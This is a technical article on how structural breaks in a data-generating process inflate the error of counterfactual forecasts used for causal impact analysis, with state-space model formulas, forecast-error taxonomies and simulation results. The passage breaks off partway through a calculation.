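# Structural breaks and counterfactual forecasts: how sudden changes in a data-generating process increase forecast error, and how to detect and allow for them

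## What a counterfactual forecast assumes, and what counts as a structural break

A counterfactual forecast estimates the values a series would have taken if an intervention had not happened. Analysts use these forecasts to evaluate advertising campaigns, court rulings and police deployments when they can't run a randomised experiment. They fit a statistical model to data from before the intervention, use it to forecast the period afterwards, and take the difference between the observed and forecast values as the effect. The method depends on the data-generating process, which is the actual mechanism that produces the series, including its random part. If that process changes suddenly and lastingly for reasons unrelated to the intervention, the forecast will be wrong and the estimated effect will include its error.

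Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models*, worked through a typical case. One of Google's advertisers in the United States ran product ads beside search results for six weeks, and the outcome of interest was the daily number of visits to its website from the results page. Counting clicks on the ads would overstate the gain, because some people who clicked an ad would otherwise have clicked the ordinary link to the same site. The analyst needs to know how many visits the site would have received with no ads at all. Write $y_t$ for the visits recorded on day $t$ and $\tilde{y}_t$ for the visits the site would have had without the campaign. The effect on that day is

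$$\phi_t = y_t - \tilde{y}_t.$$

The analyst cannot observe $\tilde{y}_t$ once the ads are running, so they use a forecast $\hat{y}_t$ instead. If the site has 1,200 visits and the forecast is 1,000, the estimated effect is 200 visits. The forecast origin is the last date for which the forecast uses data on the target series, here the day before the campaign starts. The horizon is the number of days from the origin to the date being forecast.

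Even a perfect model would not predict $\tilde{y}_t$ exactly, because each day's count has a random part that cannot be predicted from earlier data. In *Let Time Tell*, Cho (2026) therefore takes the realistic target to be the expected untreated value given what the analyst can observe.

### The state-space model

Brodersen and colleagues build their forecast from a state-space model. Such a model separates the recorded series from its latent components, the unobserved parts (a level, a slope, a link to another series) that the analyst has to infer from the data. An observation equation ties each day's record to the latent components, and a state equation describes how those components move from one day to the next:

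$$y_t = Z_t^{\top}\alpha_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \sigma_t^2)$$

$$\alpha_{t+1} = T_t\,\alpha_t + R_t\,\eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0, Q_t)$$

The vector $\alpha_t$ lists the latent components on day $t$. The day's visits are the sum of these components, weighted by $Z_t$, plus observation noise $\varepsilon_t$. The next day's components are the current ones multiplied by $T_t$, plus the random shocks in $\eta_t$, where $R_t$ matches each shock to its component. The shocks have mean zero and covariance $Q_t$.

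The simplest useful version has a single component, the local level $\mu_t$, which one can think of as the site's underlying traffic:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \eta_{\mu,t}, \qquad \eta_{\mu,t} \sim N(0, \sigma_\mu^2)$$

Tomorrow's level is today's level plus a shock with standard deviation $\sigma_\mu$. This is a random walk, and it has no fixed value to which it tends to return. The local linear trend adds a slope $\delta_t$, the expected change in the level from one day to the next, and lets the slope wander as well:

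$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \delta_t + \eta_{\mu,t}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \eta_{\delta,t}, \qquad \eta_{\delta,t} \sim N(0, \sigma_\delta^2)$$

A slope that follows a random walk adapts quickly to recent data, which suits short forecasts, but it can give implausibly wide intervals over long horizons. Brodersen and colleagues therefore also offer a version whose slope reverts to a long-run value $D$, with $\delta_{t+1} = D + \rho(\delta_t - D) + \eta_{\delta,t}$ and $|\rho| < 1$.

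The remaining ingredient is regression on control series. A control series helps to predict the target, and the analyst assumes that the intervention leaves it alone. For the campaign, Brodersen and colleagues tried visits from regions where the ads did not run and, in a separate analysis, searches for keywords from the advertiser's industry. Controls are most useful after the forecast origin, because their values keep arriving when untreated visits do not. If the whole market slumps in the third week, the controls slump too and the forecast comes down with them. With $x_{j,t}$ for the value of control $j$, the model becomes

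$$y_t = \mu_t + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \beta_{j,t}\,x_{j,t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \beta_{j,t+1} = \beta_{j,t} + \eta_{\beta,j,t}, \qquad \eta_{\beta,j,t} \sim N(0, \sigma_{\beta_j}^2)$$

Setting $\sigma_{\beta_j}$ to zero fixes the coefficients (static regression), while a positive value lets the link between target and control drift (dynamic regression). Brodersen and colleagues used fixed coefficients for the campaign and drifting ones for their simulated data. *An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models*, the CRAN guide to the CausalImpact software that implements their method, warns that combining drifting coefficients with a moving level often gives the model more flexibility than the data can constrain. It recommends fixed coefficients as the safer option in that case.

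### Movement inside the model, and a change of the model

A structural break is a sudden, lasting change in the parameters of the data-generating process. Beginners often mistake any large movement in a series for a break, but a series can also move randomly while its parameters stay fixed. In a local level model, for example, the level moves through daily random shocks, and their typical size, $\sigma_\mu$, is a fixed parameter.

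Suppose the site's level is 1,000 visits the day before a campaign that has no effect. The table shows the level for five days in two scenarios that use the same five draws from a standard normal distribution. The shock size stays at 10 visits in the first scenario and triples to 30 in the second.

| Day | Random draw | Level with shock size 10 | Level with shock size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 1,008 | 1,024 |
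| 2 | −1.2 | 996 | 988 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 991 | 973 |
| 4 | +1.4 | 1,005 | 1,015 |
| 5 | +0.7 | 1,012 | 1,036 |

With a shock size of 10, the level ends 12 visits above its starting point without a structural break. A model fitted to the earlier data implies that about 95 per cent of daily steps should lie within 20 visits of zero, and all five do. With a shock size of 30, four of the five steps fall outside that range. The step on day 4 is 42 visits, or 4.2 of the old standard deviations. Under the old parameters, a step that large would occur about once in 37,000 days. The coverage of these one-day intervals, meaning the share that contain the true value, would settle at about 49 per cent.

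The shock size is much harder to infer from the levels themselves. On day 4 the levels in the two worlds are 1,005 and 1,015, and either number would be unremarkable under either shock size. An analyst also sees only visits, which are the level plus observation noise. Brodersen and colleagues simulated a break of this kind by tripling the size of the shocks to a latent component 90 days into a campaign.

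The analyst partly chooses how much movement counts as ordinary. CausalImpact uses a prior for the size of shocks to the series' level, with a default of 0.01 standard deviations of the data. CRAN's guide describes that value as typical for stable series whose controls explain most of the variation, and suggests 0.1 when in doubt. If the analyst sets the value too low for a series whose level varies a lot, ordinary movement can look like a break or an effect.

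### Four kinds of break

A location shift is a break in the mean, or equilibrium level, of a series. For example, a bypass opens, and traffic through a village falls from 9,000 vehicles a day to 6,000 and stays there. The definition is clearest for a series with a fixed mean. A local level model has no fixed mean, so a location shift appears in it as a single jump far too large to be plausible given $\sigma_\mu$.

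A drift break changes the average rate at which a latent component rises or falls ($D$ in the slope equation above). UK productivity is the standard example. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Jennifer Castle and David Hendry describe how Britain's official forecaster kept projecting the pre-2008 growth rate long after that growth had stopped. Plotted together, its successive forecasts stick out from the actual path like a hedgehog's spines.

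A volatility break is a change in the size of the random shocks that move a latent component. For example, when a central bank stops holding its currency within a narrow band, the exchange rate may be no more likely to rise than to fall, but it moves further each day. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record* (2018) treats this as a separate source of forecast instability, which can arise even when the forecasting model's coefficients do not change.

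A coefficient break changes the relationship between the target series and a control series. A large fall in output normally brings heavy job losses, and a model of unemployment can use that link. In 2020 the UK government's furlough scheme paid to keep people in their jobs, and unemployment rose far less than the fall in output would have implied. Castle and Hendry say the scheme broke a usually constant relation.

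The kinds of break overlap, because a change in a coefficient can also shift the mean. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, uses a simple series in which each value depends on the one before, $y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + c + e_t$, with a long-run mean of $c/(1-a)$. If $c$ is 200 and $a$ is 0.8, the mean is 1,000. If $a$ then falls to 0.75 and $c$ stays the same, the mean falls to 800. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call this an induced shift, and they find that detecting one does not by itself fix the forecast failure it causes. A change in the coefficient on a control series can also shift the target's mean. If the control series runs at about 1,000 a day and its coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the target falls by roughly 100 a day. Classifying breaks is still worthwhile, because an unmodelled shift in the mean biases forecasts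 in one direction, whereas changes that leave the mean alone mainly make the errors larger, as Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) show in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*.

Some changes are hard to classify. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) distinguishes a local event, which has an onset and an end, from a regime change, which persists. Only a regime change is a structural break in the sense used here. The collapse of UK output in the spring of 2020 has features of both. Castle and Hendry attribute the failed forecasts to a location shift, but much of the fall reversed as lockdowns eased. A two-month disturbance does the same damage to a forecast for a six-week campaign as a permanent one. Relationships can also change gradually, or come and go, and tests designed to find a single abrupt break may miss such changes.

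### The stability assumption

Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters of the untreated process: the sizes of the shocks, the long-run slope, and the control coefficients or the rate at which they drift. Let $n$ be the forecast origin and $m$ the last date forecast. The stability assumption is that, without the intervention,

$$\theta_t = \theta \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, n, n+1, \dots, m.$$

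The latent components may vary with their shocks, but the rules governing how they evolve must stay the same. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, similarly require the untreated outcome to keep one law of motion, so that its relationship to its own history and to predetermined covariates still holds after the intervention begins. They also require that people not react to the intervention before it starts, and that the earlier data contain enough information to forecast well. If the model includes control series, the intervention must not affect them. For example, if Canada serves as a control for an American campaign that also raises visits in Canada, the forecast will be too high and the estimated effect too small.

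Other versions of the assumption are stronger or weaker. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) assumes that the series is stationary after accounting for the covariates, which usually means that its mean and variance are constant. A random-walk level violates this assumption even without a break, so a non-stationary series does not necessarily contain a structural break. Cho assumes only that the expected untreated outcome remains the same function of the observed covariates. Because this condition restricts only the mean, it allows a volatility break, which can leave the expected path unchanged but make the stated interval much too narrow.

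Studies of many units can relax the assumption further. *Forecasted Treatment Effects* (Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner, 2023) requires forecasts to be unbiased only on average across individuals, so an overestimate for one person can offset an underestimate for another. The paper's basic method, which uses no control group, still assumes that no unforecastable shock hits everyone at once. An analyst studying one website cannot average errors across units in this way.

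The assumption applies only to the untreated process. Castle and Hendry use the unemployment model to estimate how many jobs the furlough scheme saved, so the break in the relationship between output and unemployment is the effect they want to measure. The same break would violate the assumption in a study of a retraining programme launched in the same month as the furlough scheme.

### Why the assumption weighs more than in ordinary forecasting

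Ordinary forecasters also assume stability. Castle, Clements and Hendry list it among the premises of traditional forecasting theory, along with a good model. But ordinary forecasters, unlike counterfactual ones, can find out when the assumption fails. Someone who forecasts next month's sales soon learns the actual figure, and so the one-step error, which is the difference between an observation and the forecast of it made one period earlier. A run of growing one-step errors with the same sign signals that a trend has shifted. *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, by Castle, Doornik and Hendry, uses this signal. The forecaster can then correct the model and move the forecast origin forward.

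After an intervention the untreated outcome never arrives. What the analyst can compute is a sum of two unknowns:

$$y_t - \hat{y}_t = \underbrace{(y_t - \tilde{y}_t)}_{\text{effect}} + \underbrace{(\tilde{y}_t - \hat{y}_t)}_{\text{forecast error}}$$

The gap of 200 visits might mean that the campaign added 200 visits and the forecast was perfect, or equally that the campaign added 50 and a location shift in the same week added 150. Later data on the target series cannot separate these cases without a further assumption about the shape of the effect. Moving the forecast origin forward would make the problem worse, because the model would then learn the effect as part of the baseline. For this reason, CRAN's guide instructs analysts who supply their own model to set the target series to missing from the intervention onwards.

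Castle and Hendry's forecasts of UK output from December 2019 were among the worst on record for 2020, but as counterfactuals they measure the pandemic's effect on the economy, provided that they would have been reasonably accurate without it. Nobody can check that condition for 2020 itself. An analyst can test the model on earlier years by making a placebo forecast, which starts from a pretended intervention date at which nothing happened, and comparing it with the recorded outcomes. This test cannot detect a break that occurs after the real intervention. Cho adds that such breaks become more likely as the horizon lengthens, which makes short post-intervention windows more credible.

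## How error grows with the horizon, with and without a break

Forecast error grows with the horizon even when every parameter stays fixed, because the shocks that move the latent components accumulate. How fast it grows depends on whether the shocks hit the level or the slope. A structural break adds another term to the error from the day it occurs. Each term has an exact formula for the state-space models introduced above.

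### A wandering level

In the local level model, the level $h$ days after the forecast origin is the level at the origin plus every shock since:

$$\mu_{n+h} = \mu_n + \sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\eta_{\mu,n+i}$$

Let $\hat\mu_n$ be the analyst's estimate of the level at the origin. Future shocks average zero, so the forecast is $\hat\mu_n$ at every horizon. Its error is

$$e_h = \tilde{y}_{n+h} - \hat\mu_n = (\mu_n - \hat\mu_n) + \sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\eta_{\mu,n+i} + \varepsilon_{n+h}.$$

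The mistake about the starting level, the later level shocks and the day's observation noise are independent, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_h) = P + h\,\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2,$$

where $P$ is the variance of $\mu_n - \hat\mu_n$. Only the middle term depends on the horizon. Once it dominates, the standard deviation of the error grows with the square root of $h$, and a forecast four times as far ahead is about twice as uncertain.

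$P$ is not zero because every observation of the level contains noise. The usual estimate moves each day by a fraction $\alpha$ of the latest one-step error, and the best $\alpha$ is larger when the level moves a lot relative to the noise. Suppose $\sigma_\mu$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are both 0.1 a day, the values Brodersen and colleagues used in their simulations. With a long record, $\alpha$ settles at 0.618 and $P$ at 0.0062. The standard deviation of the error is then 0.16 one day ahead and 1.35 at 180 days.

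Updating the level in this way is the same as simple exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* gives the variance of its errors as

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_h) = \operatorname{Var}(e_1)\left[1 + (h-1)\alpha^2\right].$$

Once $\alpha$ has settled, $\alpha^2\operatorname{Var}(e_1)$ equals $\sigma_\mu^2$, so the two formulas agree. The second is convenient because an analyst can measure one-step errors directly in pre-intervention data.

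A recording mistake on the last day before the intervention also affects $\hat\mu_n$. Castle and colleagues point out that such a mistake acts like a location shift at the forecast origin. With $\alpha$ at 0.618, overcounting that day's visits by 100 raises the forecast by about 62 visits at every horizon.

Good control series slow the growth of error because they explain movements that the model would otherwise attribute to the wandering level. Brodersen and colleagues report that the intervals widened more slowly in the advertising study than in their simulated illustration, and they credit the stronger controls. But a drifting coefficient adds error. If $\beta$ takes random steps of size $\sigma_\beta$, its movements after the origin add $h\,\sigma_\beta^2\,x_{n+h}^2$ to the variance. For a control at 1,000 visits a day, steps of 0.001 add an error with a standard deviation of 10 visits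 after 100 days.

### A wandering slope

In the local linear trend, the slope also takes random steps, and a shock to the slope changes the level again on every later day. The first slope shock after the origin has moved the level $h-1$ times by day $h$, the next one $h-2$ times, and so on down to one. Squaring these weights and adding them gives the slope's contribution to the variance:

$$\sigma_\delta^2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1} j^2 = \sigma_\delta^2\,\frac{(h-1)\,h\,(2h-1)}{6} \approx \sigma_\delta^2\,\frac{h^3}{3}$$

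Very small slope shocks therefore matter a great deal at long horizons. Slope shocks of 0.001 a day are a hundredth of the size of the level shocks in the example. At 30 days they contribute 0.009 to the variance, compared with 0.3 from the level shocks. At 180 days they contribute 1.93, slightly more than the level shocks' 1.8.

The analyst also has to estimate the slope at the origin, and any mistake in it is multiplied by the horizon. Uncertainty about the starting level and slope together contributes

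$$P_\mu + 2h\,P_{\mu\delta} + h^2P_\delta,$$

where $P_\mu$ and $P_\delta$ are the variances of the two estimation errors and $P_{\mu\delta}$ is their covariance. A slope that never changes still has to be estimated. With a year of earlier data and level shocks of 0.1, estimating a constant drift adds about 0.89 to the variance at 180 days, which raises the standard deviation from 1.35 to about 1.64.

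If the slope instead reverts to a long-run value, each shock to it fades. If a share $\rho$ of each deviation survives to the next day, a slope shock can move the level by at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times its own size, so the variance grows roughly in proportion to $h$ at long horizons. With $\rho$ at 0.9, the same slope shocks of 0.001 contribute less than 0.02 to the variance at 180 days, compared with 1.93 for the random-walk slope. An analyst forecasting six months ahead therefore makes a large assumption in choosing between these two slopes, even if both fit the earlier data well.

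### Cumulative and average effects

Advertisers usually care more about the total number of extra visits than about the extra visits on one day. The error in a cumulative effect is the sum of the daily errors, and those errors are strongly related because they share most of their shocks. A level shock on the first day affects all $h$ daily values, the next affects $h-1$, and the last affects one. For the local level model the variance of the summed error is

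$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{h}e_j\right) = h^2P + \sigma_\mu^2\,\frac{h(h+1)(2h+1)}{6} + h\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2.$$

When the variance of the forecast error for a single day grows as $h$, the variance of the cumulative error grows roughly as $h^3/3$. In a local linear trend, the slope shocks make the cumulative variance grow as $h^5/20$.

Treating the daily errors as independent can make intervals far too narrow. Stock controllers forecasting total demand during a delivery's lead time traditionally multiplied the one-period standard deviation by the square root of the number of periods. Snyder, Koehler and Ord, in *Lead Time Demand for Simple Exponential Smoothing* (1998), correct this rule, which understates the error when the mean moves over time. In the running example, the rule gives a standard deviation of 2.2 for the 180-day total, but the correct figure is 141. Brodersen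 and colleagues avoid the mistake by simulating whole counterfactual paths and summing each path before computing an interval.

The total makes sense for a flow, such as visits per day, but not for a stock, such as the number of subscribers on a given date. For a stock, Brodersen and colleagues suggest the running average effect. Dividing the total error by $h$ divides its variance by $h^2$, which leaves

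$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e_h) = P + \sigma_\mu^2\,\frac{(h+1)(2h+1)}{6h} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{h}.$$

Averaging the effect over the horizon removes observation noise but not the wandering level, whose contribution to the variance still grows as $h/3$. The average effect over 180 days has a standard deviation of 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the effect on day 180 alone.

More data after the intervention can therefore make an estimate worse. If the true effect is the same every day, the estimated average effect is most precise at a horizon of about $\sqrt{1/2 + 3\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_\mu^2}$ days. This is two days when the observation noise and the level noise have the same standard deviation, and 17 days when the observation noise has ten times the standard deviation of the level noise. In Brodersen and colleagues' illustration, where the effect rises and then fades, the interval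 for the cumulative effect includes zero again about five months after the intervention.

### What a break adds

Suppose now that a break occurs $k$ days after the origin, and write $s = h-k$ for the number of days since. If the standard deviation of the level shocks is multiplied by $c$, the first $k$ shocks have variance $\sigma_\mu^2$ and the remaining $s$ have variance $c^2\sigma_\mu^2$. Hence

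$$\operatorname{Var}(e_h) = P + k\,\sigma_\mu^2 + c^2 s\,\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 = \underbrace{P + h\,\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}_{\text{no break}} + (c^2-1)\,s\,\sigma_\mu^2.$$

Each day after the break adds $c^2$ times as much variance as a day before it. The forecast is still right on average, because the larger shocks are as likely to be positive as negative.

A drift break of $d$ a day moves the untreated series a further $d$ from the forecast each day, so if day $h$ is $s$ days after the break, the forecast for that day has a bias of $ds$. A location shift of size $b$ gives a constant bias of $b$ from the day after the break. Neither break changes the variance. The same reasoning gives the bias that each break adds to a cumulative effect.

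| Break $k$ days after the origin | Added to the error on day $h$ | Added to the cumulative error |
|---|---|---|
| Level shocks multiplied by $c$ | Variance of $(c^2-1)\,s\,\sigma_\mu^2$ | Variance of $(c^2-1)\,\sigma_\mu^2\,s(s+1)(2s+1)/6$ |
| Drift changes by $d$ a day | Bias of $ds$ | Bias of $d\,s(s+1)/2$ |
| Mean shifts by $b$ | Bias of $b$ | Bias of $bs$ |

Averaging a cumulative effect over $h$ periods divides its bias by $h$ and its variance by $h^2$. If the coefficient on a control series changes by $\Delta\beta$, the bias at horizon $h$ is $\Delta\beta\,x_{n+h}$, so it rises and falls with the control.

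These formulas assume that a break takes full effect at once. Castle and colleagues expect most shifts in dynamic systems to take time to complete. When they do, the recorded series bends smoothly instead of changing abruptly as in the formulas. For example, if the slope reverts to a long-run value, a change in that value alters the slope gradually, so the bias is at first smaller than $ds$.

### A tripling of level noise on day 90

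Return to the example with level and observation noise of 0.1 a day, and let the level noise triple to 0.3 after day 90. The analyst knows the original parameters exactly but has no way of knowing about the change. Without a break, the variance at day 180 would be

$$0.006 + 180\times 0.01 + 0.01 = 1.816,$$

and the standard deviation 1.35. The break adds $(9-1)\times 90\times 0.01 = 7.2$, which brings the variance to 9.016 and the standard deviation to 3.00. The forecast for day 180 is now as uncertain as a forecast for day 900 would have been under the old parameters.

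The analyst's 95 per cent interval for day 180 extends 2.64 either side of the forecast. To contain 95 per cent of outcomes it would have to extend 5.89. Its actual coverage is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(1.96\times\frac{1.348}{3.003}\right) - 1 \approx 0.62,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. More than a third of such intervals would miss the true value. Harvey and Delle Monache (2009), in *Computing the mean square error of unobserved components extracted by misspecified time series models*, give algorithms for this kind of calculation in larger state-space models, where the analyst uses one model and a different, known one generates the data.

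The table compares the tripled noise with a drift break of 0.02 a day and a location shift of 1.8, all starting on the same day. The drift break also produces a bias of 1.8 by day 180.

| Day | Error s.d., no break | Error s.d., noise tripled | Coverage, noise tripled | Coverage, drift break | Coverage, location shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 94% | 95% | 54% |
| 120 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 74% | 92% | 63% |
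| 150 | 1.23 | 2.51 | 66% | 84% | 69% |
| 180 | 1.35 | 3.00 | 62% | 73% | 73% |

The location shift lowers coverage most at the start. Coverage then recovers, but only because the interval keeps widening around a forecast that is still wrong by 1.8. The drift break has almost no effect for a month, and then its effect grows steadily. When the noise triples, coverage falls quickly at first and then levels off towards 49 per cent, which is also the coverage of one-day intervals for the level when its shocks triple.

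The cumulative effect is less sensitive to the tripled noise. The standard deviation of the 180-day total rises from 141 to 199, and the interval's coverage falls to 83 per cent. Shocks before day 90 affect more of the daily values than later shocks do, so they contribute more to the total.

On day 180, the tripled noise looks worse than the drift break both by coverage and by mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the bias), which is 9.0 against 5.1. But about 91 per cent of the errors from the drift break are positive, so the forecast is usually too low and the estimated effect too high. If a company averages its estimates from 100 campaigns, with independent shocks and the same kind of break in each, the standard deviation of the average error falls from 3.00 to 0.30 under tripled noise, but the bias under the drift break stays at 1.8.

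In a single study, too, a drift break eventually adds more to mean squared error than noisier shocks do, because its squared bias grows as $s^2$ while the extra variance from noisier shocks grows only as $s$. In this example, the drift break adds more from 200 days after the break.

### The sources of forecast error

Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with Breaks*, use taxonomies that split a forecast error into its sources, and they find that the damage from a break depends on which features of the model change. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, extend the approach to models with outside variables, which correspond to control series. Their models describe series that return to a fixed mean. With one target and one control, such a model is

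$$y_t = M + a\,(y_{t-1} - M) + \beta\,(x_t - \kappa) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $M$ is the target's mean, $\kappa$ is the control's mean, and $a$, between $-1$ and 1, is the share of yesterday's deviation that carries over to today. Suppose that all the parameters change at the forecast origin, and mark their new values with a star. If the analyst knew the old parameters exactly and observes the control throughout, the error at horizon $h$ is

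$$\begin{aligned}
e_h ={}& (1-a_*^h)(M_*-M) && \text{shift in the target's mean}\\
&- \beta\,\frac{1-a^h}{1-a}\,(\kappa_*-\kappa) && \text{shift in the control's mean}\\
&+ (a_*^h-a^h)(y_n-M) && \text{change in persistence}\\
&+ \sum_{i=0}^{h-1}(a_*^i\beta_*-a^i\beta)(x_{n+h-i}-\kappa_*) && \text{change in response to the control}\\
&+ \sum_{i=0}^{h-1}a_*^i\,\varepsilon_{n+h-i} && \text{new shocks}
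\end{aligned}$$

The two mean shifts bias the forecast. The remaining terms multiply something that averages zero, so they affect the spread of the errors but not their average. In their book on the subject, Clements and Hendry conclude that shifts in deterministic factors, such as intercepts and trends, are the main source of systematic forecast failure.

A control can cancel part of this bias. If the target's mean falls only because the control's mean has fallen, and $a$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the first two terms cancel. A model without the control would have the full bias from the shift in the target's mean. Hendry and Mizon find that a control reduces forecast failure only when its own mean shifts. If its mean stays constant, leaving it out makes the errors more variable but adds no bias.

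The persistence term averages zero only if the target is as likely to be above its mean as below it when the forecast begins. This may not hold in evaluation work. For example, a company that launches campaigns when its traffic is low will tend to have $y_n$ below $M$, so a change in persistence would bias its forecasts in a consistent direction.

Estimation mistakes, omitted variables and measurement errors add more terms. Hendry and Mizon count 19 terms when the forecaster must also forecast the control, and consider it almost impossible to tell from the errors which terms caused them. An analyst making a counterfactual forecast observes the control after the intervention, and so avoids the terms that come from misforecasting it.

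### Why misspecification alone rarely causes forecast failure

Castle and colleagues define forecast failure as forecasts doing significantly worse than the model's past performance would suggest. They argue that a wrong model rarely causes forecast failure unless something also changes. Suppose a target depends on a control, $x_t$, that the analyst doesn't know about. The estimated intercept absorbs the control's average contribution, so the model omits only $\beta(x_t-\kappa)$, which averages zero. This omission makes the forecasts less precise, but it also made the model fit the earlier data less well.

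For example, suppose the omitted control moves the target by a typical 30 visits a day and everything else moves it by 40. The full model's errors have a standard deviation of 40. The incomplete model's errors have a standard deviation of 50, both before and after the forecast origin. Its 95 per cent interval is wider, at 98 visits either side instead of 78, but still covers 95 per cent of outcomes. By contrast, a model that matches the earlier process perfectly will be biased as soon as the target's mean shifts.

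The argument holds only if the process is stationary, the model has an intercept and the standard errors are correct. Castle and colleagues note that leftover positive correlation between successive errors can make the estimated standard errors too small, so that a test wrongly signals a change. A process with a wandering level is not stationary, and ignoring this can make the intervals of a long counterfactual forecast much too narrow. If the analyst in the running example treated the level as fixed after the origin and used the one-day interval at every horizon, it would cover about 19 per cent of outcomes on day 180 even without a break, compared with 62 per cent for the correct model after the noise has tripled.

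### When other changes shift the mean

A change in coefficients leaves the forecast unbiased only if the target's mean stays the same. In the equation above this condition looks easy to satisfy, because $M$ is a separate parameter and the coefficients multiply deviations from means. Real processes need not keep the mean separate. Take a version with no intercept:

$$y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad M = \frac{\beta\kappa}{1-a}$$

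A change in $a$ or $\beta$ will normally move the target's mean and bias the forecast, unless the control's mean $\kappa$ is zero. In that case the target's mean is zero whatever the values of $a$ and $\beta$.

Hendry and Mizon illustrate this with a simulated series in which $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, $\beta$ is 1 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 1. When the control has a mean of zero, the one-step forecasts after the break stay within their intervals, even though the intervals are now incorrect. When the control's mean is 5, the same change in $a$ doubles the target's long-run mean from 10 to 20, and the forecasts clearly fail. Including the control in the model makes almost no difference, even when its future values are known. For a forecast that keeps its original starting date, as a counterfactual forecast must, the bias is $10(1-0.75^h)$. This is 2.5 after one period and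 7.6 after five, and approaches 10 as $h$ grows.

Most series that analysts evaluate, such as visits, sales or jobs, have means well above zero, so this is the usual case unless a change in the intercept happens to offset the shift.

Castle and colleagues also say that shifts in the means of the explanatory variables add no bias. That is true only if the forecaster measures each variable from its new mean. A counterfactual model normally keeps the old mean, so the second term of the taxonomy remains. Suppose a control with a coefficient of 0.8 falls by 100 visits a day for a reason that does not affect the target. In a model with no carry-over from one day to the next, the forecast falls by 80 visits a day while the target stays the same, and the analyst wrongly credits the campaign with those 80 visits.

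## What simulations show about error and horizon

The formulas above describe an analyst who knows every parameter and misses only the break. In practice, analysts also have to estimate the parameters, and they sometimes choose the wrong model. Simulations can measure the resulting error because the researcher generates the untreated series and can compare each forecast with it. In the published simulations, error grows with the horizon when the level of a series wanders, and it grows much faster after a volatility break. But it can fall as the window lengthens if the series is stationary and the analyst averages the effect over the whole window.

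### A six-month campaign with and without a break

Brodersen and colleagues generated daily series from 1 January 2013 to 30 June 2014 and started a simulated campaign on 1 January 2014. This gives a year of earlier data and 181 days of campaign. Each untreated series follows the local level model with drifting coefficients, here with two controls:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \sum_{j=1}^{2}\beta_{j,t}\,z_{j,t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \sigma_\mu = \sigma_\varepsilon = 0.1, \qquad \sigma_\beta = 0.01$$

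The controls $z_{1,t}$ and $z_{2,t}$ are sine waves with periods of 90 and 360 days. Both coefficients start at 1 and the level starts at zero, and all three follow random walks. To add the campaign's effect, the researchers multiplied the series by $1+e$ from 1 January 2014 onwards, with $e = 0.1$ for a 10 per cent effect.

The fitted model and the process that generated the data both consist of a local level and a regression with drifting coefficients. Any error therefore comes from random shocks and estimation, not from a badly chosen model. Under these favourable conditions, when the true effect was 10 per cent, the 95 per cent intervals for single days contained it about 95 per cent of the time, however long the campaign had run.

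Intervals with the right coverage can still be too wide to be useful. Brodersen and colleagues ran 256 simulations for each of several effect sizes and declared an effect when the 95 per cent interval for the six-month total excluded zero. They missed effects of 1 per cent or less in about 90 per cent of simulations, but detected a 25 per cent effect in most.

To see how accuracy changes during a campaign, they fixed the effect at 10 per cent and calculated the absolute percentage error in each day's estimate. For series $i$ on day $t$, this is

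$$a_{i,t} = \frac{|\hat\phi_{i,t} - \phi_t|}{\phi_t},$$

where $\phi_t$ is the true effect and $\hat\phi_{i,t}$ is the estimate. These percentages are much larger than ordinary forecast errors, because the effect is much smaller than the series. Suppose a site would have had 1,000 visits without the campaign and has 1,100 with it. A forecast of 970 is wrong by only 3 per cent, but the estimated effect is then 130 visits instead of 100, an error of 30 per cent. With a 10 per cent effect, the percentage error in the effect is always ten times the percentage error in the forecast.

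When the parameters stayed fixed, the average error across the 256 series rose steadily during the campaign. In a second simulation, the researchers tripled the size of one kind of shock on 1 April 2014, 90 days into the campaign, and the error then rose much faster. They did not report coverage for the second simulation.

Percentage error is an awkward measure for these series. A sine wave averages zero over a full cycle and the level starts at zero, so the series can cross zero under the published equations. When a series is near zero, the true effect is too, and even a small forecast error becomes a very large percentage. Unless the controls included a constant that is missing from the equations, a few series near zero could dominate the average. The direction of the result still matches the variance formulas.

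### Which shocks tripled

Brodersen and colleagues describe the break in two different ways. In the text, they write that they tripled the noise in the regression coefficient, from 0.01 to 0.03. In the caption to the plotted results, they write that they tripled the noise in the local level, which would take it from 0.1 to 0.3. The example in the previous section uses the second version.

The two changes have such different consequences that simple arithmetic can show which one fits the results. The calculation depends on the amplitude of the sine waves, which the paper does not give. Assume that each wave runs between −1 and 1, that the change in the text applies to both coefficients, and that the analyst knows both coefficients at the forecast origin. The level and the observation noise then contribute 1.816 to the error variance on day 180, as before. The drifting coefficients add

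$$180 \times 0.01^2 \times (z_1^2 + z_2^2) = 0.018\,(z_1^2 + z_2^2),$$

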